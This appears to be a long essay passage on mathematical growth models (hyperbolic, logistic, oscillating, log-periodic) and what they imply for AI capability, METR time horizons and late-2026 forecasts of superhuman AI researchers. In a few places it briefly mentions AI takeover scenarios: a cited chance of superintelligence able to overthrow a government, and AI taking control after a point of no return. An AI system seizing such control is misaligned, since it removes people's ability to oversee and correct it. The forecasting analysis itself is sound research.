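2. Output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, L, as (AL)^(1−α). The exponent is below 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output.
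3. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas: dA/dt = BLA.

If α is 1/3, the first two assumptions make the population proportional to A². The population's growth rate is then twice that of technology, or 2BL, so dL/dt = 2BL². This is again the power law with p = 2, and other values of α change only the constant.

Kremer tested this against population estimates going back to 1 million BC and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population. The model also implies that larger populations should have advanced faster while the continents were cut off from one another. Technology did progress fastest in Eurasia and Africa, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This comparison has only four cases, which differ in much besides population, but it tests the mechanism and not just the shape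 of a curve.

Only the first assumption failed. As people grew richer, they stopped turning extra output into extra children, which broke the loop between technology and population. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to run more AI researchers, without waiting for children to grow up.

Johansen and Sornette describe a related model that needs no population growth. Technology, A, improves in proportion to A^θ K^β, where K is capital, and a fixed share of output becomes new capital. A singularity occurs if θ + β is above 1. With θ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, ideas and capital together produce a singularity, though neither could alone. If K includes the computers that run AI researchers, this model is close to the economy-wide loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Kremer's model may therefore fit a future AI economy better than it fits people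 today. But it assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, and the evidence from research is that they do.

Taagepera's model of population, technology and resources, published in 1979, has more ways for growth to change. Technology, T, grows as

dT/dt = h[P/(U + P)]^m T

where P is the population and U is a characteristic size. When P is far below U, more people mean faster progress, as in Kremer's model. When P is far above U, the bracket is close to 1, extra people make no difference, and technology grows at the steady rate h. People also use up a stock of resources, although advanced societies learn to recycle them or stop using more per person.

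At first the population follows a hyperbola whatever happens later. The rest depends on which limit it reaches first:

| What happens first | Population growth afterwards |
|---|---|
| Resources run short | Levels off, then probably declines |
| Recycling becomes effective, or use per person stabilises | Stays hyperbolic until one of the other limits takes over |
| The population becomes large while resources remain | Doubly exponential, with no singularity |

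Sandberg notes that growth can shift from one kind to another very quickly. A hyperbola that fits the early data perfectly wouldn't show which row of the table comes next. The table also omits the limit that the world actually reached, because better technology never lowers the birth rate in this model.

The third row has a plausible counterpart in AI. If a laboratory had so many AI researchers that adding more no longer helped, growth would continue without a singularity. Resource depletion is a weaker comparison, because a training run occupies chips for a while but doesn't use them up.

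### Oscillation as a sign of a singularity

In a model with a late restraint, oscillation is what happens instead of a lasting runaway. Johansen and Sornette argued that it can also be a sign that a singularity is on its way. Their formula for the population is a hyperbola-like trend multiplied by a wave:

N = (t* − t)^z [b + c cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The fit also included a constant, which came out at about zero. In the formula, z is the exponent of the trend, b and c set the sizes of the trend and the wave, and φ shifts the wave in time. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, the wave repeats whenever that time shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). The best fit had ω = 6.3, which makes the factor about 2.7. If one peak comes 100 years before the singularity, the next ones come about 37, 14 and 5 years before it. Physicists call this pattern log-periodic and have found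 it in materials that are about to break and elsewhere. Johansen and Sornette had also reported it in the period before stock market crashes.

With the fitted values, the wave is about 8% of the trend, which is enough to speed up and slow down population growth but not to reverse it. A century before the singularity, the growth rate would vary between about 0.9% and 1.9% a year. This oscillation in the pace of growth resembles the staircase that most restraints on AI would produce, except that each step is shorter than the last.

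The best fit put the singularity in 2056, and a second solution put it in 2079. To see how stable the result was, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on seven variants of the data, dropping a few points from either end or adding a recent one. The variant that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different answer. They based their published date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, on the others. A more complicated version of the formula, fitted to 210 years of the Dow Jones share index, gave 2053.

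This agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. From AD 1 to 1998, the fitted wave goes through only about three and a half cycles, and the first 1,500 years contain just four data points. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that statistical models generated the population figures for past centuries, so some of the wiggles may come from those models. They also say that direct fits of a power law have many solutions that fit almost equally well. For the Dow, they discarded all but five fits, mostly because the parameters were outside the range they considered reasonable, which was based partly on their earlier work on crashes.

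Johansen and Sornette's treatment of the slowdown is even harder to accept. Population growth had been slowing since 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date. They argued that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity, and took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun. Their argument has some merit, but if both faster and slower growth count as evidence of an approaching singularity, the population data can hardly count against one.

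The Dow forecast was easier to test. Johansen and Sornette calculated that the index, then at about 11,000, would reach 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking extrapolations closer to the singularity with "a 'hand-full of salt'". The Dow closed at 52,297 on 12 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *DJIA Falls 0.36% to 52297.09* (2026), and its record high was 54,349. It had grown about 6% a year since the forecast, but reaching 100,000 required almost 9%.

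Others have found dates close to 2052 in different data. Gerald Hawkins listed the great shifts in human thinking and proposed that each interval between them is a quarter as long as the one before, which gives 2053. Sandberg points out that this is based on five data points. Laurent Nottale and colleagues applied a log-periodic law to the economic crises of Western civilisation and got 2080, give or take 30 years. People choose which events belong on such lists, and they remember more of the recent ones, so the intervals tend to shrink whether or not history is accelerating.

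A log-periodic pattern could arise in AI if each generation brought a burst of progress followed by a lull. In Solomonoff's model, the time left before the singularity halves with each generation, so the bursts would form a log-periodic wave with a factor of 2. These waves would get shorter, unlike cycles caused by a delayed restraint, which stay about the same length if the delay does. But telling the two apart would take several full cycles, and by then a real singularity would be close.

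### One history, several curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and estimated how much each had added to the complexity of the world. An S-curve fit the estimates best, with the present about halfway up, so Modis concluded that change should now begin to slow. Ray Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. Modis then criticised Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent.

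Neither curve deserves much confidence. Modis assumed that a turning point matters more if the next one follows soon after it, so closely spaced recent events automatically count as large. An S-curve in one technology is also weak evidence about overall progress. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée found that progress in fields such as power and speed was faster than exponential overall, although each technology followed an S-curve.

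In 1992 Modis and Alain Debecker argued that when S-shaped growth happens in separate steps, it can fluctuate irregularly before it takes off and again after it levels off. Their mathematics is closely related to May's, so it too applies only to quantities that can fall. Annual sales, spending on AI and the number of new models released each year can all fall, so the fluctuations would be most likely to appear in these.

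There is a similar disagreement about total economic output. Robin Hanson fitted two million years of output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Sandberg reports that this fitted better than a hyperbola. In this model the growth rate jumps abruptly between eras but there is no singularity, and predicting the date of the next jump requires guessing how many doublings each era lasts.

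David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a more careful model in 2020. Earlier modellers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman put random shocks into the growth equation itself, so that a good or bad century affected everything after it and the model gave a range of possible futures. When he fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, though he did not take infinity literally. He also checked how surprising each period was given the earlier data, and found that growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted. In a version with natural resources, the economy could collapse as well as explode.

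The year 2047 is close to Johansen and Sornette's 2052, but it doesn't independently confirm their date, since both depend on the same long acceleration before the twentieth century. Roodman's model is most relevant to AI as an argument about what could restart that acceleration. If machines can do the work of people, the economy can once again produce its own workers. The model can't be used to predict when that will happen, because the data before 2019 don't measure how close AI is to replacing researchers.

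### The AI winters

AI research has had its own booms and busts, and researchers call the periods of low funding AI winters. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government cut most of its funding for the field. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to similar cuts in AI research. A second boom followed in the 1980s, based on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. It ended late in the decade, when these systems proved expensive to maintain and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed.

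Funding fell and work slowed in each winter, but the techniques survived. Companies kept using the expert systems that worked. Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, became popular in 1986, before the second winter, and is still used to train today's models. The field lost some of what it had built, such as the specialised computers, and many researchers moved to other subjects. Even so, the winters are an example of a staircase, with capability holding roughly steady while investment rose and fell.

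Late feedback caused the AI winters. Sponsors paid for promises and found out years later that the results fell short. Their disappointment grew when AI improved more slowly than they expected. This feedback differed from a ceiling, and it was not closed-loop restraint as defined here, because higher capability would have weakened it.

An AI winter could still happen today if companies spent far more than their products earned. But AI contributed almost nothing to AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, so the old winters had no amplifying loop to interrupt. A new winter would leave behind models that can do research, and surviving companies could keep running them on their remaining chips.

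## Could measurements show which path AI is on?

The population forecast failed because a curve that fitted the past well gave no warning of what would later restrain growth. Measurements of AI capability have the same weakness. The table compares three invented paths that all start at 1:

- The runaway follows the power law with p = 1.05 and k = 0.46 a year, and becomes infinite after about 43.5 years.
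- The levelling-off path is a logistic curve with g = 0.5 a year and a ceiling of 1,000.
- The oscillating path has the same g and ceiling, but its restraint arrives four years late, as in Hutchinson's equation.

| Year | Runaway | Levelling off | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 58 | 52 | 54 |
| 12 | 639 | 288 | 382 |
| 16 | 9,700 | 749 | 2,010 |
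| 20 | 225,000 | 957 | 1,880 |
| 24 | 9.4 million | 994 | 80 |

By year 8, capability has risen more than fiftyfold, but the highest curve is only 13% above the lowest. The oscillating path passes its ceiling in year 14 and doesn't start to fall until year 18.

More precise data would help with these particular curves, but not with every curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restraint that has no effect until capability is halfway to its ceiling. Growth is exactly exponential until then, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would contain no information about the ceiling. With more ordinary S-curves, early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a poor one of the ceiling, and this reverses after the turning point.

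Forecasters who fit S-curves also tend to put the turning point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the date of the forecast, until the actual turning point arrived. Predicted dates for peak oil have moved later in much the same way since the 1950s. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, which is true but leaves the timing open.

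### A test that ran out of tasks

This has already happened with AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's task horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and estimated its turning point as 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was below about five hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, the most that METR can measure reliably.

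Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it. They also fitted a more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens out. This divergence would have been a good test, but METR's plot ends in May, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so the test suite could no longer measure the best models by the time the forecasts diverged.

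Even below that limit, the measurements are rough. One of the method's main researchers, writing for METR (2026), estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues against fitting logistic curves for now, because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. A separate reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried several shapes of growth and found that the data couldn't show which was right.

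A change of pace is easier to detect than the shape of the whole curve. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months if all models sped up together. Real data are messier, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows. But a faster pace is compatible with every path in the table.

### What a finite record cannot prove

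Ord shows that part of this problem would remain even with perfect data. Whether capability has a finite-time singularity depends on the total time needed to climb through every future level up to infinity, but any record covers only the levels AI has already reached.

Suppose that dA/dt = A² until capability reaches 1,000, and that the growth rate then stays at a million. Measurements up to 1,000 would perfectly fit a path to a singularity, but growth would be linear from then on. Conversely, growth might be exponential up to 1,000 and then follow a power law with p = 1.1, which reaches infinity in finite time. Without a strong reason to trust one formula beyond the data, we can't use past measurements to establish a singularity or rule it out. Ord still considers a measured exponent above 1 to be limited evidence for a singularity.

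Rising growth rates are not proof either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30% and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite at every date. Ord points out that it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is a factor of about 1,300 after one year and 3 trillion after two.

Growth that leads to a true singularity can speed up more slowly at first. With p = 2 and a starting growth rate of 10% a month, the rate is only 11% after one month, then 12.5%, then 14%. It reaches 20% after five months and 100% after nine, and capability becomes infinite after ten. The reciprocal of the growth rate helps distinguish the two cases. Under any power law with p above 1, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. In the example with 10%, 20% and 30%, it falls quickly at first and then flattens out without ever reaching zero. Real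 data could follow a straight line for a while, as the population data did, but they couldn't show that the line would continue.

A finite record could still show that an explosion in the ordinary sense had occurred, such as a thousandfold rise in a year, but it cannot provide advance warning.

### The same progress on different scales

The shape of a curve also depends on what its vertical axis measures. Ord's example is chess, where a lead of 400 Elo rating points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts 400 points behind a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. Its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning start at 1 to 10, become even after eight years and reach 10 to 1 after 16, which is exponential growth. Over the same period, its average score rises from 9% to 50% to 91%, which is an S-curve. So one program's steady improvement can correctly be described as linear,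 exponential or close to its limit.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a fixed set of tasks starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure, M, goes from 10 to 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months the system never fails, so M is infinite. M follows dM/dt = M²/100 exactly, which is a power law with p = 2 and a finite-time singularity. The infinity disappears if progress is measured by success rate instead, and physicists call an infinity that disappears on another scale a coordinate singularity.

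METR's task horizon is somewhat like M. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, which mostly involve software. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

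The choice of scale matters more for whether growth is exponential than for whether there is a singularity. If capability goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. But this applies only when both scales are unlimited. For example, effective compute could in theory grow without limit while AI stayed mediocre at work that has no clear test of success.

### Testing the exponent

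Jafari and colleagues propose a direct test of whether p is above 1. In outline, it works like this:

1. Score successive AI systems on the same fixed benchmarks and combine the scores into one index of capability.
2. Calculate how fast the index is rising at each date.
3. Within a moving window of dates, plot the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of the index. The slope is an estimate of p.
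4. Conclude that p is above 1 only if the slope exceeds 1 by more than chance would explain.

The test assumes that the benchmarks and scoring rules never change, and that limits such as power and bandwidth aren't holding progress back. Jafari and colleagues treat a slope above 1 as evidence for a runaway only if it holds over a sustained period.

They are wrong that rescaling the benchmark results leaves p unchanged. In the chess example, p is 0 for the rating and 1 for the odds. Even moving the zero point changes p. If capability grows exponentially from 1, then p is 1, but adding 9 to every score makes p start at 10. Their own index is zero on a reference date that the tester chooses, so p depends partly on that choice.

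The test also needs a lot of data. Suppose measured speeds are typically off by a factor of about 1.6 and capability rises five- to sixfold within the window. By their formula, telling p = 1.5 from p = 1 takes about 25 independent measurements (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection). Telling p = 1.1 from p = 1 takes more than 600, which is over 50 years of monthly data. Measuring more often wouldn't help much, because speed is calculated from the difference between successive scores, and over short intervals that difference is mostly noise.

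Even a precise slope would not show what caused the growth. If rising investment alone made capability double every year, the slope would be 1 even though AI had contributed nothing to the research. To isolate the feedback loop, researchers would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more staff and chips.

Jafari and colleagues also want to use the test to certify that a singularity is impossible. This requires a slope of at most 1 and an upper bound on the speed of progress at every level of capability. They estimate from the same data how that bound changes with capability, then extrapolate it to infinity. Ord's argument rules out this extrapolation unless the bound comes from physics or engineering instead of the fitted curve.

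### Measuring the loop instead of the curve

Burtsev argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A large budget alone can produce rapid growth, and a loop just above the threshold can amplify too slowly to notice. For example, if the reproduction number is 1.05, the delay is six months and the product of hardening and speed is 1 per year, a small lead takes about 21 years to double.

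The alternative is to measure the parts of the loop over several generations of models. Burtsev's list of these parts includes the recursive gain, the share of that gain reaching the successor system (the closure), how much harder research becomes, the length of a development cycle and the transfer of improvements between organisations.

Measuring research ability requires a scale that stays the same from one generation to the next. Burtsev suggests using the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices. This is better than a benchmark percentage, which cannot rise above 100. The result still depends on which tasks are in the set, and a set of routine coding tasks would not measure how well an AI chooses research questions.

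None of these quantities has a good estimate yet, and errors in them multiply. If the recursive gain, the closure and the hardening each had an error of up to 20%, a reproduction number estimated at 1 could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.8. A fixed-budget comparison of successive models would measure gain and closure together, narrowing the range to 0.67 to 1.5. That is still too wide to tell which side of the threshold AI is on, but a clear rise in the reproduction number over several generations would be informative even if its level were uncertain.

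Cycle length, or generation time, is the easiest item to report. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to disclose their generation times, especially for initial training and for later reward-based training on tasks with checkable answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that voluntary commitments and laws will make companies report some details of automated research anyway, and those reports could include generation times.

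Doubling times can shrink towards zero even if every generation takes a year, because each improvement can be bigger than the last, so they are not a substitute for generation times. Generation times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months would be a more alarming sign, but four numbers could not show whether the sequence would continue. Engineers may be able to say more about that, since they know which steps in training, testing and building chips have a minimum duration.

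### What would reveal an oscillation?

To make a convincing case for oscillation, researchers would need to find a restraint that tightens in response to capability, measure the delay in that response and observe at least one fall in capability. A slowdown alone would not be evidence of oscillation, because growth in capability also slows when it levels off or pauses between steps.

The restraint and its delay can be measured before capability falls. Researchers could record when capability rose and when investors cut spending, regulators tightened rules or chips ran short. They would also have to check that capability caused the change, since a recession could cut investment in AI for unrelated reasons. In the table's example, someone who knew the growth rate and the four-year delay could predict in year 8 that capability would cycle permanently, when the capability curve shows almost no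 sign of it. With a one-year delay, cycles would last four years or more. If capability fell after a few months, the proposed restraint would probably not be the cause.

Evidence of oscillation would have to show a fall in capability itself, not just in its growth rate. Scores can fall without a loss of capability if the tests get harder or the analysis changes. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons. The withdrawal of one model after an accident is a single event unless the same feedback later lets capability recover and then pushes it down again. Telling whether the swings persist or shrink would take at least two peaks, and preferably more.

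Many charts of AI progress plot only the models that set a new record, so their lines can flatten but could not show a fall if one happened. Ge and colleagues, for example, used only the 15 record-setting models among the 28 that METR had tested. Detecting an oscillation would require tracking the best system in use at each date and how much work the available chips allowed it to do.

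## When would a Singularity arrive under each scenario?

Even if we knew which path AI was on, the date of a Singularity would depend on how we define it. It could be t*, the date at which an equation's solution becomes infinite, or the date at which capability crosses a chosen threshold, such as the level of the best human experts. These dates can be centuries apart.

### Infinity and arrival are different dates

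The table uses the power law again, with capability starting at 1 and k = 0.5 per year. It shows how many years capability takes to grow tenfold, a thousandfold and a millionfold, and to become infinite.

| Growth exponent, p | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinite (t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 122 | 3,996 | Never |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 19.9 | 59.6 | Never |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 | Never |
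| 1.01 | 4.6 | 13.3 | 25.8 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |

Raising p from 1.01 to 1.1 makes the model reach infinity 180 years sooner, but it makes a thousandfold gain arrive only about three years sooner. A forecaster interested in when a threshold is reached therefore doesn't need to know whether p is slightly above or slightly below 1, which the research data don't settle. Whether p could be far below 1 matters much more, because at p = 0.5 the same gain takes more than a century.

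The choice of threshold matters less when feedback is strong. Raising the threshold from a thousandfold gain to a millionfold gain doubles the wait at p = 1 but adds about six weeks at p = 1.5. Forecasts of slower growth therefore need a more precise definition of superintelligence than forecasts of a strong runaway.

A minimum generation time rules out a finite-time singularity but may barely change the date at which AI overtakes people. In Solomonoff's model, computer speed doubles ten times in almost exactly four years and becomes infinite within days after that. If each doubling must take at least a month, speed never becomes infinite, but the first ten doublings take only about three and a half months longer.

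### A ceiling or a cycle near the threshold

If capability levels off, the date depends on how far the ceiling is above the threshold. Suppose capability starts at 1, follows a logistic curve with g = 0.5 a year, and has to reach 1,000. With no ceiling, this takes 13.8 years. A ceiling of 10,000 adds two and a half months, but a ceiling of 1,100 adds almost five years. If the ceiling is 1,000 or less, capability never reaches 1,000.

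The oscillating path in the previous section has the same growth rate, a ceiling of 1,000 and a restraint that arrives four years late. It ends up cycling between about 70 and 2,900, with about 17.6 years from one peak to the next. What happens depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | Capability never reaches it |
| 1,000 | Capability passes it in year 14, falls below it in year 21 and passes it again around year 32 |
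| 50 | Capability passes it in year 8 and stays above it |

If a Singularity means crossing a threshold of 50, it arrives without an explosion. Growth is close to an ordinary exponential at that point, and the later swings all stay above 50.

With a threshold of 1,000, the Singularity arrives in year 14 if the first crossing counts as the arrival, and in year 19 if capability must stay above the threshold for five years. If it must stay above for ten years, the Singularity never arrives, because each spell above the threshold lasts only about seven.

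The right rule depends on why someone wants the date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the things people mean by AI "timelines", and distinguishes the development of a system, its effects on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. If seven years above the threshold are enough for AI to take control, a later fall in capability doesn't help, so the date to forecast is the first crossing. A government planning pensions around permanent automation would want the stricter rule.

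A Singularity can also arrive under a late restraint when a prompt one would have prevented it. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a threshold of 2,000, the logistic path never reaches the threshold, but the oscillating path stays above it for nearly four years in its first cycle. If the restraint could only stop growth, not reverse it, as would be true of most restraints on AI, capability would rise to about 2,900 by year 18 and stay there.

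### What a chance of "never" does to a median

A forecaster who thinks capability might level off below the threshold has to put some probability on "never", which can make the median much later. Suppose the chance of "never" is 40%. The median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%. Since the chance of arrival at any date is only 60%, the median is the date by which the probability of arrival, given that it happens at all, reaches 50/60, or 83%.

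For example, suppose that a Singularity, if it comes, is equally likely at any time in the 30 years from the start of 2027.

| Chance of "never" | Share of the arrival forecast needed | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Start of 2042 |
| 20% | 62.5% | Late 2045 |
| 40% | 83% | Start of 2052 |
| More than 50% | – | None |

In this example, a 40% chance of "never" moves the median ten years later but only lowers the chance of arrival within three years from 10% to 6%. So a distant median, or no median at all, is not a reason to ignore the next few years.

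Surveys don't always make clear whether the median they report is conditional or overall. Burtsev cites a panel of 205 experts whose conditional median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. If the condition was that AGI arrives at all, and the experts also gave a 40% chance that it never will, their overall median would be later than 2065.

A small change in probabilities can also move the median a lot when a forecaster combines very different paths. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to the runaway with p = 1.5, which achieves a thousandfold gain in 3.9 years, 30% to the exponential, which takes 13.8 years, and 25% to a ceiling below the threshold. The median is 13.8 years. If new evidence moves six percentage points to the runaway, the median drops by about ten years, to 3.9 years.

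### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Burtsev calculates how feedback would affect the interval between AGI and superintelligence. The feedback delay is six months in every scenario, and only the recursive gain varies.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 years |
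| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 years |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 months |

Burtsev chose the 24 years so that AGI without feedback would arrive in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. The 72-year interval without feedback in the first row also depends heavily on the superintelligence threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 on Burtsev's scale, where AGI is at 0.5, would cut the interval to 32 years.

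Feedback affects the arrival of superintelligence far more than the arrival of AGI. Even the weakest feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, but AGI by less than three. Two people could therefore nearly agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will.

Burtsev also compares a world of rival blocs, which put more effort into research but share less, with an open world in which laboratories put in less effort but learn a lot from one another. The rival blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years against 9.8, but the open world reaches superintelligence first, after 12.6 years against 13.4, because strong sharing amplifies progress more.

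A shortage of computing power could delay superintelligence even if its software is developed quickly. For illustration, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, after allowing for better algorithms, and that the effective supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when the software for AGI is ready, it will be enough for superintelligence 15.6 years later. In the rapid scenario, the software for superintelligence would be ready in five months, but there wouldn't be enough computing power to run it for more than 15 years after that. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, though. If it needed ten times as much as AGI, the supply would be sufficient after 6.4 years.

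In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size and speed of an explosion driven only by better software, starting from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. Their estimate combined three uncertain quantities: how much automation would speed up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%.

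A year here means a year of progress at recent rates, from better software and more computing power together, which they equate with roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. Three years is therefore a thousandfold gain. Ten years would be ten-billionfold, and the returns to research could easily fall below 1 before software improved that much. Davidson has said that the figure for the limits of software involves a fair amount of guesswork, but the estimate is still helpful because it separates the claim that research will be automated from the claim that an enormous jump will follow. By their figures, a jump of more than three years is more likely than not, and a jump of more than ten is unlikely.

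Dwarkesh Patel expects a jump whose size falls between those two. He imagines AI research making as much progress in one year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so by Davidson and Houlden's figures, the chance of such a jump would be between 20% and 60%.

### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November, led several people to revise their dates. They were not all forecasting the same thing:

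- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the AI Futures Project's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.
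- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year Patel would have said at least the better part of a decade.
- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
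- The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The figure is in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).
- Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

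TED-AI and Patel's milestone are nearly the same. SAR is narrower, because a system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be poor at law or medicine. Christiano's milestone concerns what AI could do to a government, which depends partly on how well the government defends itself.

A single date can mislead because Erdil's 20% is for an explosion, while his 2040 median covers every route to full automation, including gradual ones. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability, but it is enough to put Kokotajlo's median within the next two years and Erdil's in 2040.

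### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the group used METR's findings to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

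The group then forecast SAR in several ways. One extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates the speed-up that AI companies' staff report in their own work and gives mid-2028. A third uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives late 2027. These three methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so they don't assume a runaway, but they still put the SAR threshold within two years.

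The group's full model does include that extra speed. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date for SAR in those was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because that implied slower acceleration. The February date deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, since it comes from a small set of histories that were very unlikely under the model. A model whose predictions were so far off may have the wrong structure, and keeping only its most extreme runs does not fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no strong conclusion.

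The methods also rely on some of the same evidence. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. If this computing power grew twice as fast as usual, overall progress could be about 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power.

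Tadepalli also doubts the polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which is close to the definition of SAR. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a 1.3-fold speed-up in research work and only about a 1.1-fold overall acceleration.

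OpenAI's question is better than a poll about speed because researchers must say what they would give up. But it compares new AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also concerns a different company. Tadepalli thinks the true effect of AI is larger than the survey implies, though not by much. If so, the strongest evidence for SAR in 2027 is considerably weaker than the AI Futures Project believes.

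### What the dates assume

The step from SAR to TED-AI depends much more on a runaway. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a later milestone in AI research, so faster research brings it sooner. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of training data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. Patel also assumes a large jump in capability after research is automated.

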